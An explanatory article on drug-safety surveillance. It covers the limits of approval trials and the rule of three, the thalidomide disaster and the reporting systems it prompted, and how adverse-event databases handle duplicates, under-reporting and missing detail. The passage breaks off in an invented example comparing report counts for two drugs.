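# Drug-safety signals and the delay before withdrawal

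## Why some drug harms appear only after approval

Regulators approve drugs based on clinical trials, which usually show whether a drug works and which side effects are common. Trials are much less likely to detect harms that affect one patient in several thousand or take years to develop. These harms tend to appear once doctors prescribe the drug to large numbers of people. *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012), from the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, describes such discoveries as "part of the normal, natural history of approved drugs".

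Few drugs are withdrawn because of harms found after approval. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that Canada approved 528 new active substances between 1990 and 2009, and that 22 of them (4.2%) later left the market, nearly all because of harm. New warnings are more common. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* examined 185 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2001 and 2010. By April 2013, 53 of them had led to a safety letter to health professionals or a withdrawal in at least one of four countries. That number will probably rise, since the newest drugs had been on sale for little more than two years.

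In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug. For medicines that go through the EU's central procedure, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the evidence and the European Commission grants the authorisation. The manufacturer still has duties after approval. Under the definitions in the EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024), the company must maintain a risk management plan, which describes the drug's safety profile, how the company will learn more about it, and how it will prevent or reduce the risks. A company can also stop selling a drug on its own initiative.

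### What approval trials can show

The best evidence in an application comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients receive the drug and which receive a placebo or another treatment. With enough patients, the groups should be similar in age, illness and habits, including habits that nobody measured. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, this suggests that the drug caused the difference. A placebo group also shows how often events such as heart attacks or rashes happen to similar patients without the drug, which is called the background rate.

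Companies design pre-approval trials to test whether a drug works. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, point out that most of these trials study fairly small, selected groups under strict conditions, and that the EU sets no formal minimum for trial size or length.

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), the European text of an international guideline, covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that do not threaten life. It recommends that about 1,500 people take such a drug before approval, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for a year. It emphasises six months because of evidence that most adverse events first occur in the early months of treatment. A programme of this size should measure events that affect about 1% of patients within three months, but the regulators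 who agreed the guideline did not expect it to characterise events rarer than 1 in 1,000. They asked for more patients where animal studies or related drugs gave cause for concern, or where the benefit was small or would reach only a fraction of the people treated.

Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval of new medicines*, reviewed the EMA's public assessment reports for 498 medicines that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023. About half of the medicines had been studied in fewer than 1,000 people before approval. The median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. The median for vaccines was far higher, at 9,772. The yearly median for all medicines fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards, which Bouwman and colleagues attribute to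 more drugs for rare diseases and narrowly selected patients, and to faster approval routes.

The reported share of long-term medicines falling short of the recommended exposure rose from 20% in the previous decade to 46%, or 71 medicines. This result needs careful interpretation because the assessment reports for 57 of those medicines gave no usable six-month figure. Only the other 14 had a known shortfall in six-month exposure.

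### The rule of three

If 3,000 people take a new drug in trials and none develops liver failure, the result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a real risk. The upper 95% confidence limit for the rate of liver failure is about 3 divided by 3,000, or 1 in 1,000.

Let *p* be the true risk for each patient. One patient escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* patients escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest risk that still fits the data reasonably well is, by convention, the one that would produce a clean record 5% of the time:

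(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small risks ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug's trials develops liver failure, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, according to the rule of three. If a million people then take the drug, about 1,000 of them could develop it.

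| People studied, with no case among them | Upper limit on the risk | Cases this would mean among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 1,787 | about 1 in 600 | about 1,700 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

The figure 3/*n* is an upper limit, not an estimate, so the true risk may be zero. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, the rule works for samples above about 30, but when no harm is recorded, readers should also ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it and how long they followed the patients. The limit is higher for subgroups because they contain fewer patients. If only 150 of the 3,000 patients were over 75, the trials cannot rule out a risk of up to 2% for people of that age.

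When a reaction turns up only in reports from ordinary practice after approval, regulators tell companies in their guidance to estimate its frequency from the trials, again using the rule of three, because the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of cases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that this can make a reaction not seen in the trials look more frequent than it is. For example, a reaction that affects one user in 100,000 may be listed with a frequency of up to 1 in 500 because the trials had only 1,500 patients.

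Heart attacks caused by a drug are harder to detect than liver failure, which almost never happens to people who are not taking a drug that causes it. In an invented trial, 24 of 3,000 people given a drug have heart attacks, compared with 16 of 3,000 given a placebo. The relative risk, which is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group, is 1.5. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of relative risks reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.8 to 2.8. The results are therefore compatible with the drug preventing a fifth of heart attacks or nearly tripling them. If the true relative risk is 1.5, a million users would have roughly 2,700 extra heart attacks, and no individual doctor would find any of them unusual.

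### Duration and the choice of patients

A larger trial does not help detect a harm that takes longer to develop than the trial lasts. In 2012 the EU approved Picato (ingenol mebutate), a gel for actinic keratosis (rough patches of skin caused by sun damage). Bouwman and colleagues report that 1,165 patients had used the gel during its development, for three days at most. Picato left the EU market in 2020 because of an association with skin cancer. Trials with ten times as many patients but equally short follow-up would have been no more likely to reveal this association.

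Even a drug that meets the international guideline has limited long-term evidence. If 100 patients take it for a year and none has a serious reaction, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the one-year rate of such reactions at 3%, the figure in the European Medicines Agency text.

Trial patients also differ from the people who later take the drug. The FDA's *Clinical Therapeutics and the Recognition of Drug-Induced Disease* notes that trials generally include few children and elderly people and cover only the uses the company is testing. After approval, doctors also prescribe the drug for other conditions and to patients who have several illnesses and take other medicines. A drug may therefore pose a risk in practice that did not exist for the people in its trials.

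### Events, reactions and signals

If a patient uses Picato and develops skin cancer a year later, the cancer is an adverse event, which means any harmful occurrence after a person takes a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. It becomes an adverse reaction when somebody suspects or knows that the drug caused it. If the patient's doctor reports the cancer without being asked to, the European Medicines Agency counts it as a suspected adverse reaction unless the doctor expressly rules out the drug as the cause.

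A signal is information that suggests a drug may cause a harm not yet known or fully described, and that is strong enough to justify investigation. It may come from a cluster of reports, a trial, or a laboratory finding. Many signals turn out to be false.

Researchers often check a safety signal with an observational study, which compares people who took the drug in ordinary care with people who did not, without assigning treatments. Such studies can follow hundreds of thousands of patients for years, so they can detect rare and delayed harms that approval trials miss. However, they are prone to confounding, a misleading association caused by another difference between users and non-users. For example, Picato gel was used to treat actinic keratosis, and people with that condition have usually had a lot of sun exposure, which also causes skin cancer. A comparison of Picato users with the general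 population would therefore show a raised relative risk of skin cancer even if the gel were harmless.

Comparing the gel's users with patients who used another treatment for the same condition removes much of the problem, but perhaps not all of it, because doctors may have chosen the gel for patients with worse skin. A randomised trial would remove that doubt, but it would have to be large, last for years, and expose people to the suspected harm. Much of the argument over individual drugs is about which of these imperfect kinds of evidence to believe.

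### The ladder of action

When a signal looks serious, the mildest response available to regulators and companies is to keep the drug on sale on the same terms while one of them collects more data. Regulators often plan for this from the start. Bouwman and colleagues found that 178 of the 498 medicines they studied came with a commitment to further safety work after approval.

The next step is a warning, which may be a new line in the official product information, a letter to doctors, or, in the United States, a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a drug's label. The step after that is restriction, which limits who may prescribe or receive the drug but keeps it on the market.

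Suspension halts a drug's authorisation or marketing but allows the drug to return. In 2013, US marketing of the cancer drug ponatinib (Iclusig) was suspended because of life-threatening blood clots and severe narrowing of blood vessels. According to *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, it returned after two months because the benefits outweighed those risks for a narrow group of patients. Withdrawal removes a drug from a market altogether.

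Regulators add warnings to drugs more often than they withdraw them. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved through a faster route between 2011 and 2020. Thirty-three later gained new warnings or precautions, six gained new boxed warnings, and two left the market for safety reasons. Regulators don't have to take these actions in order, and the same risk can justify a warning for one drug and withdrawal for another, depending on how much each drug helps patients and what else they could take. The law partly determines how much proof each action requires.

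*US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) lists 166 drugs that left the US market between 1955 and 2026. Manufacturers discontinued 88 of them and the FDA banned 78. The split is approximate, because the list includes the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) among the bans even though its manufacturer, Merck, took it off sale itself.

The reasons for withdrawals are also hard to establish. Companies discontinue drugs because of harm, poor sales, or both, and Bindel and Seifert could not always tell which. Of the 42 medicines in the European study that had lost their authorisation, only Picato had safety as the company's stated reason. Companies cited commercial reasons for the other 41, and a count that relies on such statements may miss some withdrawals in which harm played a part.

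### From the first harm to the end of use

Between a patient's injury and the last prescription, a typical case passes through seven stages:

1. Harm: patients suffer adverse events that the drug has in fact caused.
2. Report: a doctor, patient or company suspects the drug and tells somebody who collects such suspicions.
3. Detection: an analyst notices a pattern and identifies a signal.
4. Assessment: the regulator and the manufacturer weigh all the available evidence on it.
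5. Confirmation: further evidence makes a causal link convincing, or refutes it.
6. Decision: the regulator or the manufacturer chooses a step on the ladder.
7. End of use: doctors stop prescribing the drug and patients stop taking it, at least where the risk is too high.

Real cases don't always follow this order. A trial may reveal a harm that nobody had reported, and a regulator may act before confirmation if the danger is grave enough. The terms also vary. In the EU's formal procedure, "confirmation" comes before the full assessment and means only that a signal deserves discussion at EU level, not that the drug caused the harm.

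Delays can occur at every stage, and the total time a dangerous drug stayed on sale doesn't show where they occurred. Two drugs might each leave the market ten years after launch, with the fatal reaction first reported in year nine for one and in year one for the other. Most of the first drug's delay came before anyone had voiced a suspicion, perhaps because the reaction was rare or slow to develop, or because doctors did not recognise it. Better reporting or active searches of medical records might have shortened it. The second drug spent nine years under suspicion, so the explanation must lie in how people investigated the reaction and decided what to do. Studies of withdrawn drugs therefore measure more than one interval. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, for example, measures the time from launch to first report and the time from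 launch to first withdrawal.

Even the second interval overstates what people could have known, because researchers pick out the first report only once they know that the drug was harmful. When that report arrived, it was one suspicion among many, most of them about drugs that are still on sale.

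## Thalidomide and the first adverse-reaction reporting systems

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide without prescription in October 1957, under the name Contergan. Companies in other countries sold it under other names, and many doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug damaged the nerves of some adults who took it for months and caused severe malformations in babies whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. Several governments responded by setting up national systems to collect doctors' reports of suspected adverse reactions to drugs.

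Grünenthal advertised thalidomide as non-toxic, largely because mice survived enormous doses of it. According to Ruthenberg's *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy* (2016), the company needed no official permission to test it on people. Those tests did not include a thorough search for side effects and were too short to reveal harms that develop slowly.

### Nerve damage in adults

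Reports of nerve damage began in 1959. On 31 December 1960 the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) published a letter from Leslie Florence, a Scottish general practitioner, about patients who had taken thalidomide for eight months to two years. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, they had pins and needles, first in the feet and then in the hands, along with cold extremities, night cramps and occasional unsteadiness. The symptoms subsided when they stopped taking the drug, which strengthened Florence's suspicion that it was to blame. He had also noticed neurological symptoms in himself. According to *Dr Alexander Leslie Florence* (2018), a biography from Aberdeen's medical society, Med-Chi, he wrote to the journal only after the manufacturer had told him that the drug could not have such effects.

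Grünenthal already knew of similar cases. Ruthenberg quotes an internal document of 14 April 1960 in which Heinrich Mückter, who led the company's research, wrote that reports of side effects were increasing and that doctors and pharmacists wanted Contergan to require a prescription. He said the company must do everything to avoid a prescription requirement, because over-the-counter sales made up a substantial part of its turnover. Contergan brought in almost half of Grünenthal's revenue that year. The company applied for prescription-only status in May 1961, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2012).

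The nerve damage could have justified a warning, a prescription requirement or a limit on how long people took the drug. *Peripheral Nerve Dysfunction in Middle-Aged Subjects Born with Thalidomide Embryopathy* explains that the risk of nerve damage in adults rises with the dose, so such limits would have protected many of them. But a single tablet at the wrong point in pregnancy could cause the full range of malformations. Neither a time limit nor a prescription requirement would have prevented this. Sweden and Canada sold thalidomide only on prescription, and each had more than 100 affected children.

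Withdrawing thalidomide in early 1961 because of nerve damage alone would have prevented many of the later birth defects. Regulators would have had to decide that a sleeping pill was not worth the risk of lasting injury, at a time when its apparent safety in overdose seemed a real advantage. A warning against use in pregnancy would have required someone to ask whether a drug that injured adult nerves might also harm a fetus.

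### The link to birth defects

The first baby known to have been affected by thalidomide was born on 25 December 1956, before the drug went on sale, to the wife of a Grünenthal employee. Nobody connected the baby's condition with the drug. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, credit the doctors Kosenow and Pfeiffer with describing a new type of malformation in 1960. Doctors in many places noticed an increase in cases in 1961. Many of the babies had phocomelia, in which the hands or feet grow close to the trunk because the upper part of the limb is missing or poorly formed.

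Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, came to suspect thalidomide partly because of its effect on adults. The James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* describes an affected baby's mother who developed tingling and weakness in her hands and feet while taking the drug. In Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*, a father tells Lenz that he suspects Contergan, the German brand of thalidomide, because he has read that the tablets can damage nerves. Earlier publicity about the nerve damage might therefore have led someone to link the drug to the birth defects sooner.

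Lenz found that 41 of 46 mothers of babies with phocomelia had taken thalidomide early in pregnancy, according to Sydney University Press. He telephoned Mückter on 15 November 1961 and presented his findings at a conference in Düsseldorf three days later. On 26 November the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* published his suspicions, and Grünenthal withdrew Contergan the next day.

William McBride, an Australian obstetrician who had prescribed thalidomide freely, independently reached the same conclusion. In *Thalidomide and congenital abnormalities*, a letter to *The Lancet* on 16 December, McBride (1961) wrote that about 1.5% of all babies had congenital abnormalities, but that he had seen multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug in pregnancy.

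### Why case reports were enough

A case report describes what happened to one patient or a few, with no comparison group, but it can be strong evidence if the event almost never happens without the drug. Suppose 20 of a doctor's patients take thalidomide in pregnancy and four of them (20%) have malformed babies. At McBride's background rate of 1.5%, the expected number of affected babies is 20 × 0.015 = 0.3, and the probability of four or more by chance is about 1 in 5,000. The real contrast was greater, because the 1.5% included every kind of congenital abnormality and phocomelia is extremely rare.

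McBride's observation was more convincing because Lenz had found the same pattern in another country. With many thousands of obstetricians in the world, some will see a 1-in-5,000 coincidence by chance. Lenz and Knapp also reported that about 1 in 600 newborns in Hamburg (0.17%) had the new type of malformation, while other malformations had not become more common. Better record-keeping or a general rise in birth defects would not easily explain that. Thousands of cases occurred in West Germany, where the drug was sold, and none in East Germany, where it was not.

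Thalidomide caused malformations when women took it between about 20 and 36 days after conception, and Lenz identified the period of greatest risk. The narrow window made the harm easier to miss, since many women who took the drug later in pregnancy had healthy babies. Affected babies were born months after the exposure, by which time a family might not remember a sleeping pill. When Lenz asked one father whether his wife had taken Contergan, the father wasn't sure.

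If thalidomide had only doubled the rate of all abnormalities, from 1.5% to 3%, a doctor with 20 exposed patients would most likely have seen no affected baby. The drug may also have caused many miscarriages, which are common even without the drug. *Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia* notes that the number of these miscarriages is unknown and estimates vary widely.

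### What Grünenthal knew

Mückter was reluctant even to admit to Lenz that he knew of reports of adverse effects, and Ruthenberg calls this a plain lie. When nine defendants from Grünenthal went on trial in 1968, prosecutors alleged that the company had lied to doctors, suppressed reports and paid for favourable ones. The Sydney Morning Herald reported at the time that the defendants denied this. They said they had acted promptly on the nerve damage and that nobody had proved thalidomide caused the malformations.

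It is harder to establish whether Grünenthal had earlier evidence of birth defects. The Conversation's *We need answers to the thalidomide tragedy to ensure drug safety today* summarises a book by three campaigners for people affected by the drug. They write that the US company Smith, Kline and French tested thalidomide in 1958 and declined to license it, partly because two women in its tests had deformed babies, and that a doctor at Grünenthal heard of further affected babies in 1959. Ruthenberg considers Grünenthal's handling of side-effect reports inexcusable but the effect on the fetus unpredictable. If the campaigners are right, the effect was unpredictable only in the earliest years.

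### Withdrawal in different countries

| Country | On general sale | End of sale |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | October 1957 | 27 November 1961 |
| United Kingdom | 1958 | About 2 December 1961 |
| Australia | 1 August 1960 | 29 November 1961 |
| Canada | 1 April 1961 | 2 March 1962 |
| United States | Never | Company dropped its application in March 1962 |

Canada's health department learned of the suspected birth defects at the start of December 1961 but left thalidomide on sale for another three months. The health minister later defended the delay by calling the early reports "sketchy". Some pharmacies still had the drug in mid-May 1962, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Thalidomide in Canada*. Ruthenberg writes that reports in Sweden of the German withdrawal mentioned only the brand name Contergan, so doctors and patients did not realise that the Swedish products Neurosedyn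 and Noxodyn contained the same substance.

Thalidomide sometimes remained in use after official sales ended. SBS's *Call for support for thalidomide survivors* reports that nobody in Australia tried to recall the stock held by clinics and pharmacies. The distributor warned the Australian government in December 1961, and the BBC's *Thalidomide scandal* names two survivors who were born after that warning.

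Most estimates put the number of children born with malformations worldwide at 10,000 or somewhat more, though The Conversation gives 24,000. About 40% of the children died in their first year, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Apology to all Australians affected by the thalidomide tragedy*. For West Germany alone, *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* gives some 5,000 children, while Time's *Thalidomide on Trial* reported at least 3,184 survivors and as many deaths, a total of more than 6,300. Early deaths account for much of the uncertainty. Canada has just over 100 known cases, but campaigners believe there may have been more than 400, including babies who died young. Time also reported that some 5,000 adults were believed to have permanent nerve damage.

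### Why the United States did not approve thalidomide

The US company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell thalidomide as Kevadon. US law already required manufacturers to provide evidence that a drug was safe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined the agency. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that only seven full-time and four part-time staff reviewed all such applications.

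Kelsey initially objected to thalidomide because the company had not shown that it was safe, not because she believed it was dangerous. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* describes an application that relied on testimonials instead of clinical data. At the end of the 60-day review period, Kelsey asked for better evidence and then rejected a second set of studies as flawed and insufficient.

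In February 1961 Kelsey read Florence's letter and asked Merrell about the nerve damage. She also began to wonder what the drug might do to a fetus, and asked the company to show that it was safe in pregnancy. Merrell never supplied that evidence, according to *The Canadian Tragedy*, an account by TVAC, Canada's association of thalidomide survivors. KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) quotes a memo of 26 September 1961 in which Kelsey recorded raising both concerns again with Merrell's representative, who wanted the drug on the market by Christmas. Lenz telephoned Grünenthal seven weeks after that memo.

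The Canadian government had approved thalidomide on the same information in under 11 weeks. Its reviewers could not have known about Florence's letter, because the approval came on 22 November 1960, more than five weeks before the BMJ published it. But they could have reconsidered once the letter appeared, because the drug did not reach pharmacies until April 1961.

Ruthenberg points out that Kelsey could not have known that thalidomide caused birth defects, and that the outcome was partly luck. But her approach did not depend on predicting that harm, because the company had to show that the drug was safe and she could withhold approval until it did.

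Her decision did not protect everyone in the United States, because Merrell was allowed to give the drug to doctors for testing. TVAC counts 17 recognised US victims. One of these doctors, the Ohio obstetrician Ray Nulsen, gave it to pregnant women without telling them they were part of a test. Merrell's medical director wrote an article, published under Nulsen's name, that dealt mainly with the last third of pregnancy, when thalidomide does not cause malformations. Yet Ruthenberg reports more than a dozen documented malformations and stillbirths among babies Nulsen delivered himself. If he had kept proper records of who took the drug and when, he might have discovered the harm before Lenz and McBride.

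### The laws and reporting systems that followed

In October 1962 the US Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using evidence from well-controlled clinical trials rather than testimonials. This requirement would not necessarily have stopped thalidomide, because the drug did work as a sedative and trials that excluded women in early pregnancy could not have revealed the malformations.

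Animal tests would have helped only if they had used a species sensitive to thalidomide's effect on the fetus. Ruthenberg notes that nobody required tests for birth defects at the time and that nobody would have known which animal to use. Researchers later found that rabbits were sensitive to this effect, unlike the rodents used in most early tests. Since 1975, European rules have required tests for birth defects in rabbits as well as in rats or mice.

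Other reforms dealt with harms that appear after a drug goes on sale. The British government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963, followed in 1964 by the Yellow Card scheme, which collected reports of suspected adverse reactions from doctors without requiring proof that the drug was responsible. Florence had been able to write only to a journal or to the manufacturer, which had a financial interest in dismissing him. The new scheme let a public body compare a suspicion like his with those of other doctors.

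The FDA introduced voluntary reporting in 1963, after working on a system since the late 1950s, and Canada followed in 1965, according to *Faint Warning*. In 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) started an international programme with ten founding countries, including Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom. The programme collected reports from the national schemes, not directly from doctors. Combining the reports let analysts find reactions too rare to stand out in one country and recognise the same substance under different brand names, which had been a problem in Sweden.

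These schemes would probably have helped most with the nerve damage, which doctors had suspected since 1959. They might have done less for the birth defects, because doctors can report a reaction only if they suspect the drug, and hardly anyone suspected thalidomide of causing birth defects for most of the time it was on sale. Anderson (2016), in *Opportunities Missed, Warnings Ignored*, examines three earlier chances to improve drug safety in Britain, including an 1893 survey of deaths under anaesthesia that some writers regard as a forerunner of spontaneous reporting. He concludes that even if the authorities had acted on all three, they would probably not have entirely prevented the disaster.

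A reporting scheme would not have removed Canada's three-month delay either. Canadian officials already knew of the suspicion and of the withdrawals in Europe, but they had not yet decided to act.

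## How a side-effect report is collected and what it leaves out

The reporting schemes that governments set up after thalidomide have grown into databases with tens of millions of entries. Most are spontaneous reports, which clinicians, patients or manufacturers submit unsolicited when they suspect an adverse reaction. Each one records somebody's suspicion about one patient. The number of reports isn't the number of people a drug has harmed, because many injuries are never reported, some are reported more than once, and some reported injuries weren't caused by the drug.

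### From the doctor to the database

Suppose a 67-year-old woman in Spain starts a new blood-pressure drug, and three weeks later her skin turns yellow. Her doctor finds liver damage and suspects the drug, but the patient also takes a statin and has just finished a course of antibiotics, either of which could be the cause. The EMA's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) asks people to report a problem even when it is unclear whether the medicine caused it, and even when the package leaflet already lists it.

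In the EU, the doctor or the patient can send the report to the national regulator or the manufacturer, which forwards it electronically to EudraVigilance, the EU database run by the EMA. In the United States, clinicians and patients can report to the FDA or the manufacturer. Their reporting is largely voluntary, but manufacturers must by law pass on what they learn.

Companies in the EU must submit side-effect reports within 15 or 90 days, depending on the case. According to the EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the agency checks the 15-day limit by counting from the day the sender received its latest information to the day the report reached the database. A company can therefore meet the deadline with a report about an injury that happened years ago. The limit shortens only the part of the delay that comes after somebody has suspected the drug and told the company.

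Staff at the company or the regulator translate the doctor's description into terms from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. This standard vocabulary lets analysts search for the same reaction in reports from many countries. But coders have many terms to choose from. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) found 24,537 in use across four large databases. One coder might enter the Spanish patient's illness as "jaundice" and another as "drug-induced liver injury". If coders enter similar cases under different terms, an analyst who searches for only one term will miss some of the cases.

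If the doctor later sends a biopsy result, that becomes a follow-up report on the same case. In 2025, EudraVigilance received 1,765,581 reports on authorised medicines, but they concerned about 1.13 million individual cases. Nearly two-thirds of the reports came from outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), because the database also collects foreign reports about medicines authorised within it. Patients in the area submitted 113,300 reports, 11% fewer than in 2024.

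The EMA also passes reports from Europe to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs VigiBase, which receives reports from about 160 countries.

### Finding duplicates

If the database doesn't link a follow-up report to the original, one patient appears as two. Duplicates also occur when the doctor writes to the regulator and the patient writes to the manufacturer, or when several companies each enter the same published case report. To prevent duplicates from published reports, the EMA runs a service that searches the medical literature and enters cases on the companies' behalf.

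*A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Uppsala centre looks for duplicate reports. Its software compares pairs of reports that share at least one drug and at least one broad category of adverse event. It raises a pair's score when details such as age, sex and dates match, and lowers it when they conflict. A match on a rarely reported drug counts for more than a match on paracetamol, because two unrelated patients could easily both have taken paracetamol. The penalty for conflicting adverse events is fairly small, since two people may well code the same illness differently.

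The method for detecting duplicate reports still makes many mistakes. When Barrett and colleagues checked a sample of the pairs of drug reports flagged by their new version, only 54% were real duplicates, compared with 41% for an earlier version. The new version found between 40% and 86% of the known duplicates, depending on the set of reports. A stricter threshold would reduce the false matches but leave more duplicates in the database.

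Duplicates can make up a large share of the reports on a particular problem. FDA reviewers examined 2,300 reports in 12 groups that the agency had assembled for safety reviews, and found that 901 of them belonged to 237 clusters of duplicates. If each cluster describes one case, the reports represent 1,636 cases, and 29% of the reports are surplus. These groups were not a random sample, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

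### The main databases in 2026

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which replaced the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), its database for drugs. The FDA had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases for different types of product. The public can now see new reports about drugs almost as soon as they enter the system, instead of waiting for a quarterly release. *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System* (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes AEMS as essentially FAERS with a new name and more types of product.

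AEMS also displays reports from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* (Fiscus, 2026) states that the VAERS website, reporting process and reporting requirements have not changed. Companies' reporting duties are also unchanged, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026).

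The FDA planned to add its databases for medical devices, food and tobacco to AEMS by the end of May 2026. Accounts conflict on whether the device database, MAUDE, has moved. Chen (2026), in a guide for device manufacturers dated 4 June, writes that its reports had moved to AEMS. But The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026), published on 15 July, describes MAUDE as a working database with monthly updates. It is also unclear whether the food and tobacco databases moved on time.

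*Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Lakhan, 2026) gives the number of drug reports in AEMS on the day it opened. The table compares that figure with the latest counts for the other databases.

| Database | Run by | Reports held | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEMS, drug reports (formerly FAERS) | FDA | 32.8 million | 11 March 2026 | Lakhan |
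| VAERS | FDA and CDC | 2.7 million | End of 2025 | Panajotovikj and Mestres |
| EudraVigilance, authorised medicines | EMA | 29.1 million, on 17.3 million cases | End of 2025 | EMA |
| VigiBase | Uppsala Monitoring Centre | 44 million | January 2026 | Barrett and colleagues |

Adding these figures together would count many reports more than once, because the databases overlap. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that VigiBase contains more than half of the reports in FAERS. The size of a single database also depends on how people count. Panajotovikj and Mestres counted 26.3 million reports in FAERS at the end of 2025, or 20.3 million after removing duplicates. Ten weeks later, AEMS showed 32.8 million, although only about 390,000 reports had arrived in 2026, so the two totals must cover different sets of records.

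### Under-reporting

Doctors may fail to report a side effect because they do not suspect the drug, as with thalidomide's birth defects, or do not find time to fill in a form. *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard*, an opinion article in The Scientist, says that about 10% of adverse events are reported, but it attributes this figure only to unnamed "experts", so the figure is only a rough indication that most events go unreported.

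Under-reporting delays the discovery of rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one user in 10,000, and doctors report 10% of the cases. Among the first 100,000 users there would be about ten cases and one report. An analyst who wanted five reports before investigating would typically have to wait until half a million people had taken the drug. If doctors reported half the cases, 100,000 users would be enough.

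Analysts can't use an average reporting rate to correct for underreporting, because the rate varies by drug and reaction. If it were always 10%, they could multiply every count by ten. But doctors are less likely to suspect a drug when the illness is common, so a drug could cause more heart attacks than liver failures and still have fewer heart attacks reported.

### Publicity and lawsuits

Reporting rates also change over time. Lakhan lists media attention, regulatory warnings and litigation among the things that can make people more likely to report an event. If a television programme raises the share of cases reported from 5% to 20%, the number of reports quadruples even though the drug is no more dangerous than before. Some of the new reports may describe genuine reactions that doctors had overlooked, so analysts can't discard everything that arrives after a news story.

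Excluding reports on Covid-19 vaccines, lawyers submitted 2.5% of the FAERS reports for which Panajotovikj and Mestres could identify the type of reporter. This was a higher share than in VigiBase or the Japanese database. The figure doesn't measure the full effect of litigation on reporting, since a patient who sees a law firm's advertisement may report directly to the FDA or ask a doctor to do so.

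The Covid-19 vaccination campaigns quickly changed the contents of VAERS. The database dates from 1990, but 57.8% of its reports involve a Covid-19 vaccine. Health services vaccinated enormous numbers of people in a short time, and the public was watching closely for side effects. Both would have increased the number of reports, whatever the risk of the vaccines, and no one can tell from the count alone how much each contributed.

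### Missing clinical detail

An assessor judging whether the blood-pressure drug damaged the Spanish patient's liver would want to know when she started each medicine, what dose she took, whether she drank heavily or had hepatitis, and whether she recovered after stopping the drug. Many reports leave out even simpler facts. Lakhan found that 38.5% of the drug reports in AEMS did not give the patient's age. According to Panajotovikj and Mestres, only 21.6% of FAERS reports and 5.8% of VigiBase reports include the patient's weight, which can matter when a normal dose is too high for a small person.

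Without a patient's age, an assessor can't tell whether a heart attack was unusual, and without dates, they can't tell whether the illness began before the treatment. Missing details also make duplicates harder to find, because sparse reports about different people can look alike, and reports about the same person may not contain enough detail to be matched.

Databases differ in completeness, perhaps partly because different people report to them. In Japan's national database, physicians submit 70.5% of reports, and 90.8% of reports give the patient's age. In FAERS, consumers submit 53.4% of reports and physicians only 25%. Excluding consumer reports would improve the average quality but lose some early suspicions, because consumers may report reactions that their doctors dismissed.

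### Why 50 reports may indicate less risk than 10

Even complete reports with no duplicates would not show how many people took the drug. Risk is the number of people harmed divided by the number exposed, and a reporting database lacks that denominator. In the invented example below, drug A has 50 reports of liver injury and drug B has 10 over the same period of use.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
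| Reports | 50 | 10 |
| People who took the drug | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
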